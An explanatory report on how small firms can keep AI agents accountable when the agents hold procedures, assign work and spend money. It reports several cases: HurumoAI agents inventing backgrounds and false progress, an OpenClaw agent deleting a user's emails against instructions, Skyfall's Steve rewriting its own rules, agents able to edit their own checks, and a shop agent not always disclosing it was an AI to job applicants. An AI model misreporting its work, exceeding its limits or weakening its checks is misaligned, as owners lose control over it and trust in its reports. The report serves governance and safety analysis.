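# Accountability when a small firm's procedures and decisions are held by an AI agent

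## What a small firm hands to an AI agent and what accountability requires

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A firm can let an agent read its email, keep its supplier records, assign work and pay its bills. An agent has standing authority when the firm permits it to act repeatedly within some area without asking each time. Some very small firms, often a founder with no employees, now partly work this way. As with employing a bookkeeper or a manager, this raises the questions of whether the owner can find out what the agent did and why, limit it in advance, and reverse its work or take over. But an agent is software, which owns nothing and cannot compensate anyone for a loss.

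### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It can draft an order to a supplier but cannot send it, and it retains nothing between conversations unless something feeds the earlier text back in. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names four components of an agent: the model, a harness, tools, and an environment. Tools are services such as email, a calendar or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach there.

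With these in place, the model can work in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, the agent transcribes and sorts the receipts, then submits them through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, a fixed script would fail, but the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again.

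Sources use the word "harness" differently. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes a software scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow, while Anthropic's policy article emphasizes instructions and guardrails. Here, the harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its memory and tools, starts its runs and can enforce rules on it. The harness sends the model text containing instructions, relevant records and a list of available tools. The model's reply may include a request to use one of those tools. The harness carries out or refuses the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

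So every action passes through software that can check it, log it or block it. A rule can be written as an instruction to the model or enforced by that software. In Anthropic's example, the harness might include an instruction to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, which the model may misapply. If payment software instead rejects anything over a hundred dollars, the limit is a hard cap, meaning that software or a bank enforces it and the model cannot exceed it.

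Memory also lies outside the model. A model can take in only so much text at once, and long jobs exceed that limit. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two common remedies. The model saves a summary of its work so far, or it writes notes to files that later sessions read. Both require choosing what to keep, and it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. The engineers therefore also keep a separate log of everything that happened. The software can add entries to this log but does not rewrite old ones. A firm needs agent memory, the files or databases that the agent reads at the start of a run and writes to afterwards, because it shapes what the agent will do next. The firm also needs the log so that a person can find out what the agent did last month.

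Finally, each run needs a trigger. In OpenClaw, a software platform for running agents, this can be a scheduled job, a periodic check of the inbox and calendar, or a webhook (an automatic message from another program). The scheduler runs in the surrounding software, "not inside the model", and saves its jobs to a file, according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, so the jobs survive a restart and closing the chat window does not cancel them.

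### A supplier's price rise, from email to payment

Suppose a café buys paper cups at $40 a case, and the supplier writes to say the price will be $46 from next month. The café's agent has standing authority to keep the supplier files, assign tasks and make purchases of up to $500.

The email arrives overnight, and an inbox check starts a run. The harness gives the model the message, the café's procedures and the supplier's file, which holds the old price, the payment terms and a note that the owner chose this supplier because it delivers quickly. The model requests an edit to the file, and the harness makes it. One of the café's procedures requires a comparison whenever a price rises by more than 10 per cent. This rise is 15 per cent, so the agent sends the assistant manager a task to get two other quotes by Friday.

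Two weeks later, the weekly stock check starts a different run. Cups are low. The file gives the price as $46 a case and contains no rival quotes, so the agent orders ten cases, pays the $460 invoice with the company card and enters the payment in the books.

Each step was reasonable, but nobody at the café decided to pay the higher price, perhaps because the assistant manager was on leave. On its second run, the agent treated a number in a file as the firm's settled position. Unless the file also recorded where the number came from, the agent could not tell whether it reflected a considered decision or an unread email.

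### Three powers and three degrees of delegation

The café has delegated three powers that in an older firm might have belonged to three people. The first is power over the firm's memory, because the agent writes down what the firm knows, how it does things and what it has decided. The second is assigning tasks to employees, contractors or other agents. The third is spending, which includes the cost of running the agent as well as paying invoices. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) reports that monthly AI bills at lean start-ups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, especially where agents run continuously.

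For each power, a firm can decide whether the agent only advises, acts after a person agrees, or has standing authority to act.

| Power | Advice | Action after approval | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Proposes a new price for the supplier file | Edits the file once the owner agrees | Edits the file on reading the email |
| Task assignment | Suggests that someone seek other quotes | Sends the request once the owner agrees | Sends the request and sets the deadline |
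| Spending | Recommends an order of ten cases | Pays once the owner agrees | Pays any invoice within its limit |

A firm sets an agent's degree of autonomy for each action, not for the agent as a whole. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The agent could then read a calendar freely but need consent before sending an invitation. Firms can also set an approval threshold, the amount or type of action above which someone other than the acting agent must agree first. Approval may cover a single step or a whole plan, and the broader the plan, the closer approval comes to standing authority while the plan runs.

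Finance chiefs appear more willing to let AI recommend decisions than make them. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), an article in a payments trade publication, reports that 52% of chief financial officers would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, while fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. The two questions concern different decisions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of giving AI authority to act. Companies with a chief financial officer are also seldom tiny, so the figures may not apply to small firms. Companies can already buy tools for delegating further, including corporate cards for agents, with spending limits and merchant restrictions, from firms such as Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate, according to PYMNTS.

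Memory influences how the other two powers are used, though it looks the most harmless of the three and is the easiest to grant without much thought. An owner who approves every payment by checking it against a supplier file that only the agent maintains has less control over spending than the permission settings appear to give.

### Four tests of accountability

In the rest of this report, an agent's act is accountable if someone can reconstruct it, it was within a limit set beforehand, a person can stop or reverse it, and an identifiable person or company bears the loss.

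Reconstructing a decision depends on an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which another person can work out what happened, who or what did it, on what authority and with what result. For the paper cups, the trail consists of the supplier's email, the edit to the file, the 10 per cent rule as it stood on the day, the unanswered request for quotes, the payment, and the owner's original grant of a $500 limit. The reasons are harder to recover than the events. If someone later asks the model for an explanation, it will generate new text, so the input it had at the time is firmer evidence.

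The firm fails the test of having set a limit in advance if the owner decides only afterwards that $460 was too much. It also fails, or nearly fails, if the limit was only an instruction that the agent could misread.

An override is a person's power, in practice as well as on paper, to stop the agent, countermand it or reverse what it did. The café can cancel an order until the cups leave the warehouse. It can also dispute a card payment, though that is less certain to work. It cannot recover the afternoon the assistant manager spent on quotes. An override also depends on someone being awake to use it. Maor Shlomo, who built the software company Base44 alone, told Nolan that he set an alarm every two to three hours at night to check that his servers were running, and so caught one outage within ten minutes instead of six hours. A surge in traffic caused that outage, rather than an agent,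 but an agent that orders stock at 3 a.m. also needs someone to check on it during the night.

The remaining test is who ultimately bears the financial loss. An AI agent has no assets, so the loss falls first on its principal, the person or company it acts for, unless a contract or a court shifts it to someone else, such as the software's vendor.

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a complete log of how a bank account was emptied lets the firm reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't meet the other requirements.

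### Segregation of duties where there is nobody to divide them among

Accountants faced a version of this problem long before software agents existed, and their main answer was to divide the work. Segregation of duties is the rule that no single actor should authorise, carry out, record and check the same transaction. In a larger café, the owner would approve the cup order, an assistant would place and pay for it, a bookkeeper would record it, and a fourth person would reconcile the books with the bank statement. A dishonest assistant would then need an accomplice, and someone who did not make a mistake would have a chance to catch it.

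The rule is standard in public finance. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the internal-control rules for federal managers, gives priority to preventive controls, which stop errors before they happen. It lists segregation of duties among the control activities that managers have to design. AGA (2026), an association of government accountants, teaches that such controls can help reduce fraud and mismanagement, and that financial software can automate many of them.

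A small firm does not have four people to spare. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that a one-year-old company had seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago, but only three or four people two or three years ago. The smallest firm is a solo founder, with no internal auditor. ASU's *How Small Teams Use AI‑Driven Systems to Increase Efficiency* describes the solo founder as strategist, marketer, salesperson, bookkeeper and customer support at once.

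A founder who works alone has always broken the rule of segregation of duties. For a long time this mattered little inside the firm, because the person who might misspend the money also owned it. When an AI agent spends the money instead, the founder still bears any loss. Segregation of duties exists to manage this situation, but the firm still has nobody to divide the duties among.

The danger exists even if the agent is honest. Suppose the email about paper cups was forged and also gave new bank details. The agent updates the supplier file, pays the new account, records the payment and, at the end of the month, compares the bank statement with the supplier file. The two match because the agent took the account details for the payment from the falsified file, so the check cannot detect the fraud. Only an independent source, such as a telephone call to the supplier, would expose it.

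One response is for the founder to approve everything. That restores a second party, but the founder is tired and often lacks the knowledge to judge. In an experiment that NYU's Stern School ran with Microsoft, Eggers had business students try to build start-ups using agents. Eggers concluded that a team without specialists is "taking it on faith" that the output is good. The founder may also see only a selection of the work. Axios' *Running your AI-first business*, a column of advice, describes a future in which month-end books "close themselves" and come with a memo on the three anomalies that deserve attention. The system that kept the books would then also choose which entries the owner examines.

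The other response is to divide the duties within the software, as AGA's remark about automation suggests. Anthropic's engineers store access credentials in a vault that the agent's working area cannot reach. A separate program fetches them when the agent calls an outside service, so the component that requests an action does not hold the credentials. Dividing the work between two agents achieves less if both read the same supplier file, because each will accept the errors the other makes by relying on it.

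### What is known about such firms

Reports from 2026 describe firms of roughly this kind, though they differ in how much authority the software has. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes ChatPRD, which sells an AI tool for product managers and has more than 100,000 users. Its founder, Claire Vo, says she is its only full-time human employee. She has nine agents with separate duties, including answering sales inquiries and managing her calendar. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents* describes Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer whose agents handle client intake, routine inquiries and financial documents. Stanciuc's *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026) reports that the San Francisco start-up has agents running three small businesses it bought,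 with mixed results, and that a human owner approves the most important decisions.

Founders reported most of this themselves. Vo and Skyfall both sell AI products, so they have a reason to describe their agents as capable, and Skyfall supplied its own results. Such accounts are better evidence that an arrangement exists than that it works. Admissions against interest deserve more weight. Shlomo, for example, told Nolan that he shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the tickets himself to stay close to the product.

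Experiments tend to give a fuller picture of failure because their organisers set out to publish what happened. The best known are Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a Claude model run a small office shop; Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where the company Andon Labs put an agent in charge; and HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with agents. The organisers could afford to lose the money and were watching for trouble, so the experiments show how such arrangements fail but cannot establish how often this happens in ordinary trade.

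Vendors' claims are the weakest evidence. In *Naive*, an undated launch notice, the vendor Naïve offers "AI employees" with their own bank account, email and credentials, and promises "No human in the loop". The notice shows what a small firm can buy. Commentary can be just as hard to verify. Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT who advocates AI-driven companies, has said that agents already run companies with real customers. Vereckey reports the remark in *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship* but doesn't name any of the companies.

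The available statistics don't count these firms either, because they don't separate founders who draft emails with a chatbot from founders whose agent holds the company card. The payments company Stripe found that the number of solo founders earning over $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, though International Business Times notes that Stripe does not credit AI with all of that growth. The US Census Bureau counted 29.8 million companies without employees, in figures that Nolan dates to 2022.

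## Where the agent keeps the firm's procedures and past decisions

An agent's memory is mostly ordinary text. In OpenClaw it is a folder of plain text files that the owner can open in any editor, and the harness copies some of them into the model's input when a session starts. The café's supplier file and its 10 per cent rule would both be in such a folder. The model's input on a given run also depends on searches and summaries, and information can be lost at each stage.

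### What the model receives

| Stage | Who can write | What can go missing | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and instruction files | The owner and, unless software blocks it, the agent | Text beyond the loading limit | The whole file, including any part the model never receives |
| Decision log and daily notes | Mostly the agent | Reasons and doubts that the agent leaves out | Every entry, but not the omissions |
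| Search of stored notes | Software selects entries | Relevant entries that the search misses | The full store, though not always the selection |
| Summary of a long session | A model | Rules and reasons that the summary omits | The summary and, in OpenClaw, the original conversation |

OpenClaw's guide to this folder, *Agent workspace*, places operating rules in AGENTS.md and persona and tone in SOUL.md. The harness loads both files in every session. A firm can also record the agent's standing authority there. OpenClaw recommends stating what the agent may do, what triggers the work, which steps need human sign-off, and when the agent should stop and ask. All of this is text that the model interprets. Even the section of AGENTS.md about tools is only guidance and "does not control tool availability".

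The owner can edit these files on a settings page. The agent can edit them too, because the folder is also the working directory for its file tools. OpenClaw's editor accepts files of about two million characters, but the harness can cut a long file short before the model receives it. Builderforce's *Agent Workspace*, the manual for a product derived from OpenClaw, gives a default limit of 20,000 characters per file, or a little over 3,000 words. If the firm's procedures manual is long, the owner could therefore see a rule on screen that the model never receives.

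The agent writes most of the decision log. In OpenClaw, decisions, preferences and lasting facts go in a file named MEMORY.md, and running notes go in a separate file for each day. Owners who want the agent to remember something should ask it to write it down. If the agent then writes "cups $46 from June" and leaves out that nobody compared prices, someone reading the file can't tell that anything is missing. OpenClaw's guide also advises loading MEMORY.md only in the owner's private session, not in group chats. This protects confidential information, but the agent may then answer an employee's question without the relevant decisions.

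The guide recommends reading only today's and yesterday's daily notes at the start of a session. Older notes reach the model only if a search finds them. The search software typically compares the current request with the stored entries and gives the model the closest matches, so a correct and readable entry can still play no part in a decision. To learn what the agent relied on, a person needs to know which entries the search returned.

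Long sessions cause a further loss. When a conversation nears the model's limit, a summary replaces the older part, a process developers call compaction. OpenClaw summarises the older history in a single request, however long the session. Recent messages stay intact and the full conversation remains on disk, so compaction "only changes what the model sees on the next turn", according to OpenClaw. The owner can still read an instruction that the agent no longer has. Just before compaction, the harness prompts the agent to save important notes, a step the user normally does not see.

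Agent designs differ in which text they keep without summarising it. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, keeps the system's instructions and the original input and summarises the rest, according to the institute's *Compaction*. It would therefore keep a rule in the opening request, but might lose one that the owner typed halfway through.

### How a stored procedure differs from a written policy

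A written policy normally has an author and a date, and it stays the same until someone with authority changes it. A procedure in the agent's memory has none of these protections unless the firm adds them. Employees misread written policies too, however, and many small firms have never written any.

The model interprets the procedure again on every run. Suppose the price of cups rises by 8 per cent in March and again in June. On one run the agent may compare June's price with March's and conclude that the 10 per cent rule does not apply. On another it may compare June's price with January's, find a rise of nearly 17 per cent and ask for quotes. A bookkeeper would face the same ambiguity but would probably settle it once and stick to the answer, whereas the agent has to settle it every time unless it saved its earlier reading. A saved reading becomes part of the procedure without anyone's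 agreement.

The agent may also rewrite the procedure, and to some extent owners want it to. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the research group Bau Lab, describes agents that install the tools they need, fix bugs and document what they learn. An agent with that freedom might notice that the owner has allowed several rises of 12 per cent and change the threshold to 15. On its next run, the agent would find only the new threshold. Skyfall's agents have changed some of their own rules.

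An agent may follow an entry that no person approved, as the café's agent did with the new price of cups. The agent's own guesses can enter the file the same way.

### Invented history at HurumoAI

Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI for his podcast *Shell Game* and began building it in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher. Two AI agents served as co-founders and three as employees. They could make phone calls, send email and use the workplace chat service Slack, and each had its own memory. The memory of Kyle Law, the agent serving as chief executive, was a Google document that listed everything that had happened to the agent since Ratliff set it up.

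In *What happens when your co-workers are AIs* (2026), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Ratliff said he gave the agent Kyle little more than the role of a start-up founder. When he asked Kyle about its background by phone, it said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in its instructions. The answer went into the memory document, which the agent consulted in later conversations, so it gave the same history again, and each repetition reinforced the story.

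The agents also invented work. They would call Ratliff to report, for example, that the company had run user tests and had 200 users, when neither was true. His rough impression, given in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, was that about 10 per cent of what they said was made up. The system also stored the agents' conversations in their memories, so a false progress report could later be mistaken for a record of work done.

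The agents had trouble retrieving true information from their records. Agents that supervised a human intern forgot what they had asked her to do. Kyle's document had reached roughly 300 pages, and Ratliff could not tell which parts the software retrieved or in what order. Bohacek found it difficult to make the agents consult particular passages. Kyle occasionally denied being an AI, although its own document recorded that it was one.

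The agents did build a working app, which Ratliff says thousands of people use. He had also designed them to imitate people and asked them about their lives, which is more likely to prompt made-up answers than asking about an invoice. He warns that small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly alter its behaviour, so nobody should read too much into an experiment without seeing the instructions. But even without a persona, an invented delivery date can enter the firm's files in the same way as an invented degree if a system saves what the model writes and later supplies it as background. Outsiders can also plant false memories, and Princeton University reports a test in which even the strongest models followed them more than half the time.

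### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from its user's inbox against her instructions, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox before she used it on her real one. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

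Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* repeats that cause on her authority, but describes an attempted deletion where she described an actual one. Yue was less certain whether standing instructions to be proactive had also played a part, as another user suggested. She replied, in a post that Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes, that she had already removed all the instructions of that kind she could find, but might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

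An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports her account of the mechanism. The researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, tools to list, read and delete email. They also gave it the same instruction not to act until told. Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), the harness compacted it. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which authorised no deletions.

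In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. Compaction can therefore cause the failure Yue described, although these results don't prove that it did so in her inbox.

The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. In 47 of these the agent happened to delete nothing, so a user would have had no sign that the rule was gone. Restating the rule straight after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

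A rule kept only in the agent's memory is therefore not a limit, because it can vanish without anyone noticing. If Yue's agent had had permission to read email but not delete it, a bad summary could not have led it to delete her messages. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that after the deletion the agent edited its own MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. Writing a rule there protects it from the next summary, but the model can still misapply the rule, and the agent can still edit the file.

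### How often memory fails

More capable models also lose rules in compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write original code. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt called for constraints that should persist. Each summary was based on the one before, so nothing restored a lost rule. Models varied widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51.

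They also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, in which users had stated 269 requirements and rules before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 per cent of these but lost some kinds more often than others: 6 per cent of the requirements for the product, 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can often continue without the rules. In their benchmark tests, the scores of the two models with the largest context limits barely changed whether the harness compacted the session early or late. An owner who judges an agent by its finished work may therefore not notice that it has lost rules.

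Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses in a wider set of tests, with summaries keeping only 17 per cent of rules on average. They mostly used smaller models and placed a single rule at the start of a very long history, so the two percentages are not comparable. Results also depended heavily on the material. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the rules in one setting and 7 per cent in another. Marking a rule as important helped somewhat. Rules about how to reach an answer or take an action fared worst with every method, and many of a firm's procedures are rules of this kind.

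Notes that agents keep for longer contain different errors. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested products that extract facts from conversations, store them and retrieve them later. They generated long conversation histories for 20 fictional users and checked the stored entries after each session. On the shorter set of histories, the products correctly made between 5 and 62 per cent of the required updates. Nearly all the failures were missed updates rather than wrong edits. In a firm, a missed update would leave last year's price or a former employee's authority on file as if it were current.

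Every product answered fewer than 70 per cent of the questions correctly. MemOS, which performed best, is made by MemTensor, where several of the researchers work. The conversations were also about invented private lives, so the figures are a better guide to how such software fails than to how often it would fail with a café's supplier records. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over long periods, adds two kinds of error that would matter for procedures: confusing the order of events and letting one rule leak into an adjacent one.

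### Remedies and their costs

Version history is the easiest remedy. OpenClaw recommends keeping the memory folder in a private repository in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files and can show or restore any of them. The café's owner could then see that the threshold had changed from 10 to 15 per cent on a Tuesday night, and change it back. But Git stores a version only on command, and if the agent gives the command, it may combine several edits in one version under an uninformative label. Someone also has to read the changes. The history does not cover conversation transcripts and settings, which are stored outside the folder.

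Review becomes easier if the firm keeps approved policy in one file and the agent's notes in another. The agent should be able to read the policy file but not write to it. The operating system has to enforce this, because separate file names don't protect the policy if the agent can edit the folder. This restriction is somewhat inconvenient, since an agent that finds an outdated procedure has to ask for a correction instead of making it.

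Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, in which a small model read each user message and copied any lasting rule to a separate list. The harness attached this list to the summary after compaction. The list captured more than 90 per cent of the rules, and the main model complied in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions when it had the list. The extra processing took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens. A failure rate of 4 to 7 per cent may be acceptable for the tone of an email, but it is too high for payments. The list also grows, so someone has to remove rules that no longer apply.

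With human sign-off, the agent can propose a policy change, but the change takes effect only when a person accepts it. Software teams already work this way. OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines*, which cover work on the platform's own code, bar agents from editing certain security-related files unless a listed owner has asked for the change or is reviewing it with them. Because this rule is only a written instruction, a firm that copies it should also set the repository to block changes that lack the owner's approval. Sign-off takes the owner's time, and the agent works to the old policy while a proposal waits. Requiring it only for changes to procedures, grants of authority and payment details would keep requests few, since most of what an agent writes is daily notes.

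Every entry should also state its source, date and status. The café's file might read, "Cups $46 a case, supplier's email of 3 May, not reviewed by owner." The source should be something the agent did not write, such as the email itself, because a model can invent a reference just as it can invent a degree. Kyle's career history, for example, could have been traced only to Kyle. Source notes do make every entry longer, which uses up some of the limited text the model can take in.

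*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking entries for contradictions before storing them, because stored errors can compound in later reasoning. Such a check could catch two different prices for the same cups, but it would help less with Kyle's degree, because that contradicted nothing on file.

A firm also needs to be able to export the memory in a form that people can use. OpenClaw's text files are easy to copy and read, but the owner has to copy the session history from a database separately. Other products give less access to what they store. Zep, for example, offered no way to retrieve the entries it had extracted from each conversation, so Chen and colleagues could not assess them.

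Even if staff can read the agent's memory, a 300-page chronological document is of little use to an assistant manager who has to order cups tomorrow. The assistant manager needs a short manual of current procedures and a list of suppliers with their terms, and someone has to check both regularly against what the agent is using. This takes some of the time the owner hoped to save, but the firm will need the same documents if it ever has to run without the agent.

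## How the agent assigns work to other agents and to people

In the café example, the assistant manager never got the two quotes due on Friday, and the agent later paid the higher price. The agent had chosen a suitable person and set a date, but nobody was responsible for noticing that the work had not been done. Firms with several agents can have this problem many times a day. They can manage it with an orchestration system, which is software that divides work into tasks, records who has each one and starts the agents that carry them out.

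### From a goal to a list of tasks

Paperclip is an open-source orchestration system that a firm can run on its own server. Its developers advertise it for "zero-human companies" and explain it with the line "If OpenClaw is an employee, Paperclip is the company". A person writes a goal, such as building a note-taking app that earns $1 million a month, and then adds agents, from any provider, to fill roles such as chief executive, engineer, designer and marketer. Before work starts, the person reviews and approves the chief executive agent's strategy and sets budgets. The person can then follow the work and its cost on a dashboard.

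The roles form an organisation chart. Its reporting lines can determine which agents may assign work to which others, and who receives a problem that an agent cannot solve. If the café set a goal of cutting its supply costs by 5 per cent, the chief executive agent might ask a purchasing agent to review supplier prices, and the purchasing agent might create a separate task for each supplier. Each task is a database record with a description, the goal it serves, the agent or person assigned to it, and a status such as open or done. The open tasks form a queue. If each task keeps its link to the goal, the owner can trace a puzzling request about napkins back to the goal of cutting supply costs.

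If two agents check the queue at the same moment, both may find an open task to order ten cases of cups and start on it. The café then gets twenty cases and pays $920. A lock prevents this because the database checks that the task is free and marks it as taken in one indivisible step, so the second agent's request fails. But an agent can crash after it pays the supplier and before it marks the task as done. Once a timer or a person releases the lock, the next agent may pay again unless it first checks the bank record.

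Agents in such a system work intermittently. Paperclip wakes them with a signal called a heartbeat and accepts any agent that can receive one. A woken agent typically looks for tasks, does what it can and stops. Waking one agent every hour means 720 runs in a 30-day month, and a run can cost money even when the queue is empty. Longer gaps are cheaper but slow the work, because a task that passes through three agents may have to wait for each of them to wake.

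Escalation moves a task up the reporting line when whoever was assigned it cannot finish it. The software can do this automatically after a missed deadline or a set number of failures. Leaving it to the agent's judgement is less reliable, because an agent that wrongly treats a task as finished will not ask for help. HurumoAI's agents, for example, reported user tests that had never taken place. The reporting line also has to end with a person who will read the message about the escalated task.

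A chart of roles drawn up in advance can leave one out. *Four Cycles on a Real Orchestration Platform* (Wordy, 2026) describes a test by the software group Radius Red, in which a company of Paperclip agents took the group's own framework, CodeCrew, through four rounds of work on two throwaway game projects. The agents completed five milestones, and the test produced 68 numbered findings. It also revealed a role that the group had not defined. The gap did little harm because the projects were disposable, but in a working firm, a task that belongs to no role may sit in the queue or go to an agent that has no instructions for it. In a café, that task might be checking whether a delivery arrived.

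### Skyfall's three businesses

Skyfall AI's system, Steve-001, is a network of agents that assigns work inside real companies. In July 2026 Skyfall planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months. According to Gizmodo, the AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and human involvement would gradually shrink. NextView, an investor in Skyfall, described the human work as signing legal papers, setting up the first systems and filing taxes.

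By November Skyfall had bought three businesses. Stanciuc reports that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 per cent at one of them, while at another it was still about 3 per cent below its level at purchase. The third had been on the system for only a week. Skyfall AI's launch announcement leaves out the shortfall and describes the second business as stable and winning new customers after five years of decline, which can be true even if revenue was still slightly below its level at purchase.

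It is hard to judge how much of this Steve achieved. The announcement gives the first business's growth as a multiple, without dollar amounts, and a small business can double its revenue by winning a few customers. It measures the growth over the last quarter but gives the time on Steve as "over two months", so some of the growth may have come earlier. A new human owner with money for advertising might have done as well. Skyfall also planned public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions, scheduled jobs and system changes, but the businesses would be anonymous, so outsiders could not check these detailed records against the businesses themselves.

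Skyfall had earlier evidence that agents were poor managers. Late in 2025 it published Mini Amusement Parks, a business simulator. According to Stanciuc, human players ran the simulated park several times better than the leading language-model agents. Models have improved considerably since then, and running a small software company differs from running a simulated park.

The human owner sets Steve's goals and permissions and approves the most important decisions. Before an action runs, a policy engine checks it against an ordered list of rules, taking into account the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, Steve could refund up to $30 on its own, and larger refunds would wait for the owner. The rule that applied stays attached to the decision, which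 should help anyone who later asks what authority Steve had to act.

### The website update that two agents kept returning

During a routine website update at one of the businesses, a growth agent assigned an engineering agent to put the new version live, and the engineering agent immediately sent the task back. They kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one of them lacked the necessary access. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent decides what happens when agents disagree.

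A lock would not have prevented this loop, because only one agent held the task at a time and each handover could have been valid. The database would have shown an assignee and recent activity, as it would for a task progressing normally. Neither agent had a duty to see the task finished, so in that sense neither owned it. The human owner was responsible for the whole business but could act only after learning of the problem, and Skyfall's account does not mention an alert.

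Simpler remedies were available. The system could have counted handovers and sent the task to a person after the second return. It could also have checked an agent's access before assigning it a deployment. The coordinating agent settles who decides, but if its information about access is wrong, it may give the task to the agent that cannot do it. If it then grants the missing access, it widens that agent's authority for the sake of one ticket.

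Skyfall credits the new rule to Steve and does not name anyone who approved it. According to Skyfall, the policy engine applies the owner's rules to such changes, so the owner may have approved the whole category in advance. That would give Steve standing authority to change how it assigns work. The new rule looks sensible, and an owner would probably have accepted it. But Steve can also change how it breaks work into tasks and which tests it uses to check the results.

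The policy engine's list contains rules "learnt over time" as well as the owner's. Skyfall states that improvements must stay within the owner's limits, but whether they do could depend on the order of the list. Suppose the system learns that refunds of up to $50 keep long-standing customers, while the owner requires approval for refunds over $30. If the engine stops at the first rule that fits, a $45 refund goes out without approval when the learnt rule comes first, but waits when the owner's rule does. An owner would need to know the order, and Skyfall's announcement does not give it.

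Letting agents change tests needs particular care. Justin Bartak, a developer at Orbyt Labs, recounts in *The Blueprint for the 100x Developer* (2026) that an outside review found his agents could edit the checks on their own work. Such an agent can get a failed task accepted by weakening the test. It may do so without meaning to deceive anyone, because it can mistake a failing test for a faulty one. Even a measure that has not been tampered with can lead an agent to change its rules in ways the owner would dislike. Steve compared different versions of its customer emails and rewrote its instructions to match the ones that performed best. If it judged them by sales, for example, the instructions could come to favour emails that promise too much.

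### Luna and the staff of Andon Market

At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent assigns work to people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the shop and put an agent called Luna in charge of opening it and running it profitably. Luna had a corporate card, a $100,000 budget and internet access. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. The shop opened in April 2026.

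Luna wrote the job listings, interviewed the candidates and hired two full-time workers, whose employment Fortune (2026) describes. By August it had hired three people, one of them part-time, according to Pirate Wires. *An AI built a boutique with $100,000* reports that Luna did not consistently tell applicants it was an AI. Some applicants may therefore have been interviewed without knowing that their manager would be an AI.

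Luna handles inventory, pricing and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna sends its instructions through Slack. It failed to schedule a worker for one day, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. A human manager in the shop would notice that mistake at once, but an agent has to check the cameras or wait for someone to tell it.

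Luna supervises the shop partly through security cameras. It has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover seen on camera for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same employee sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

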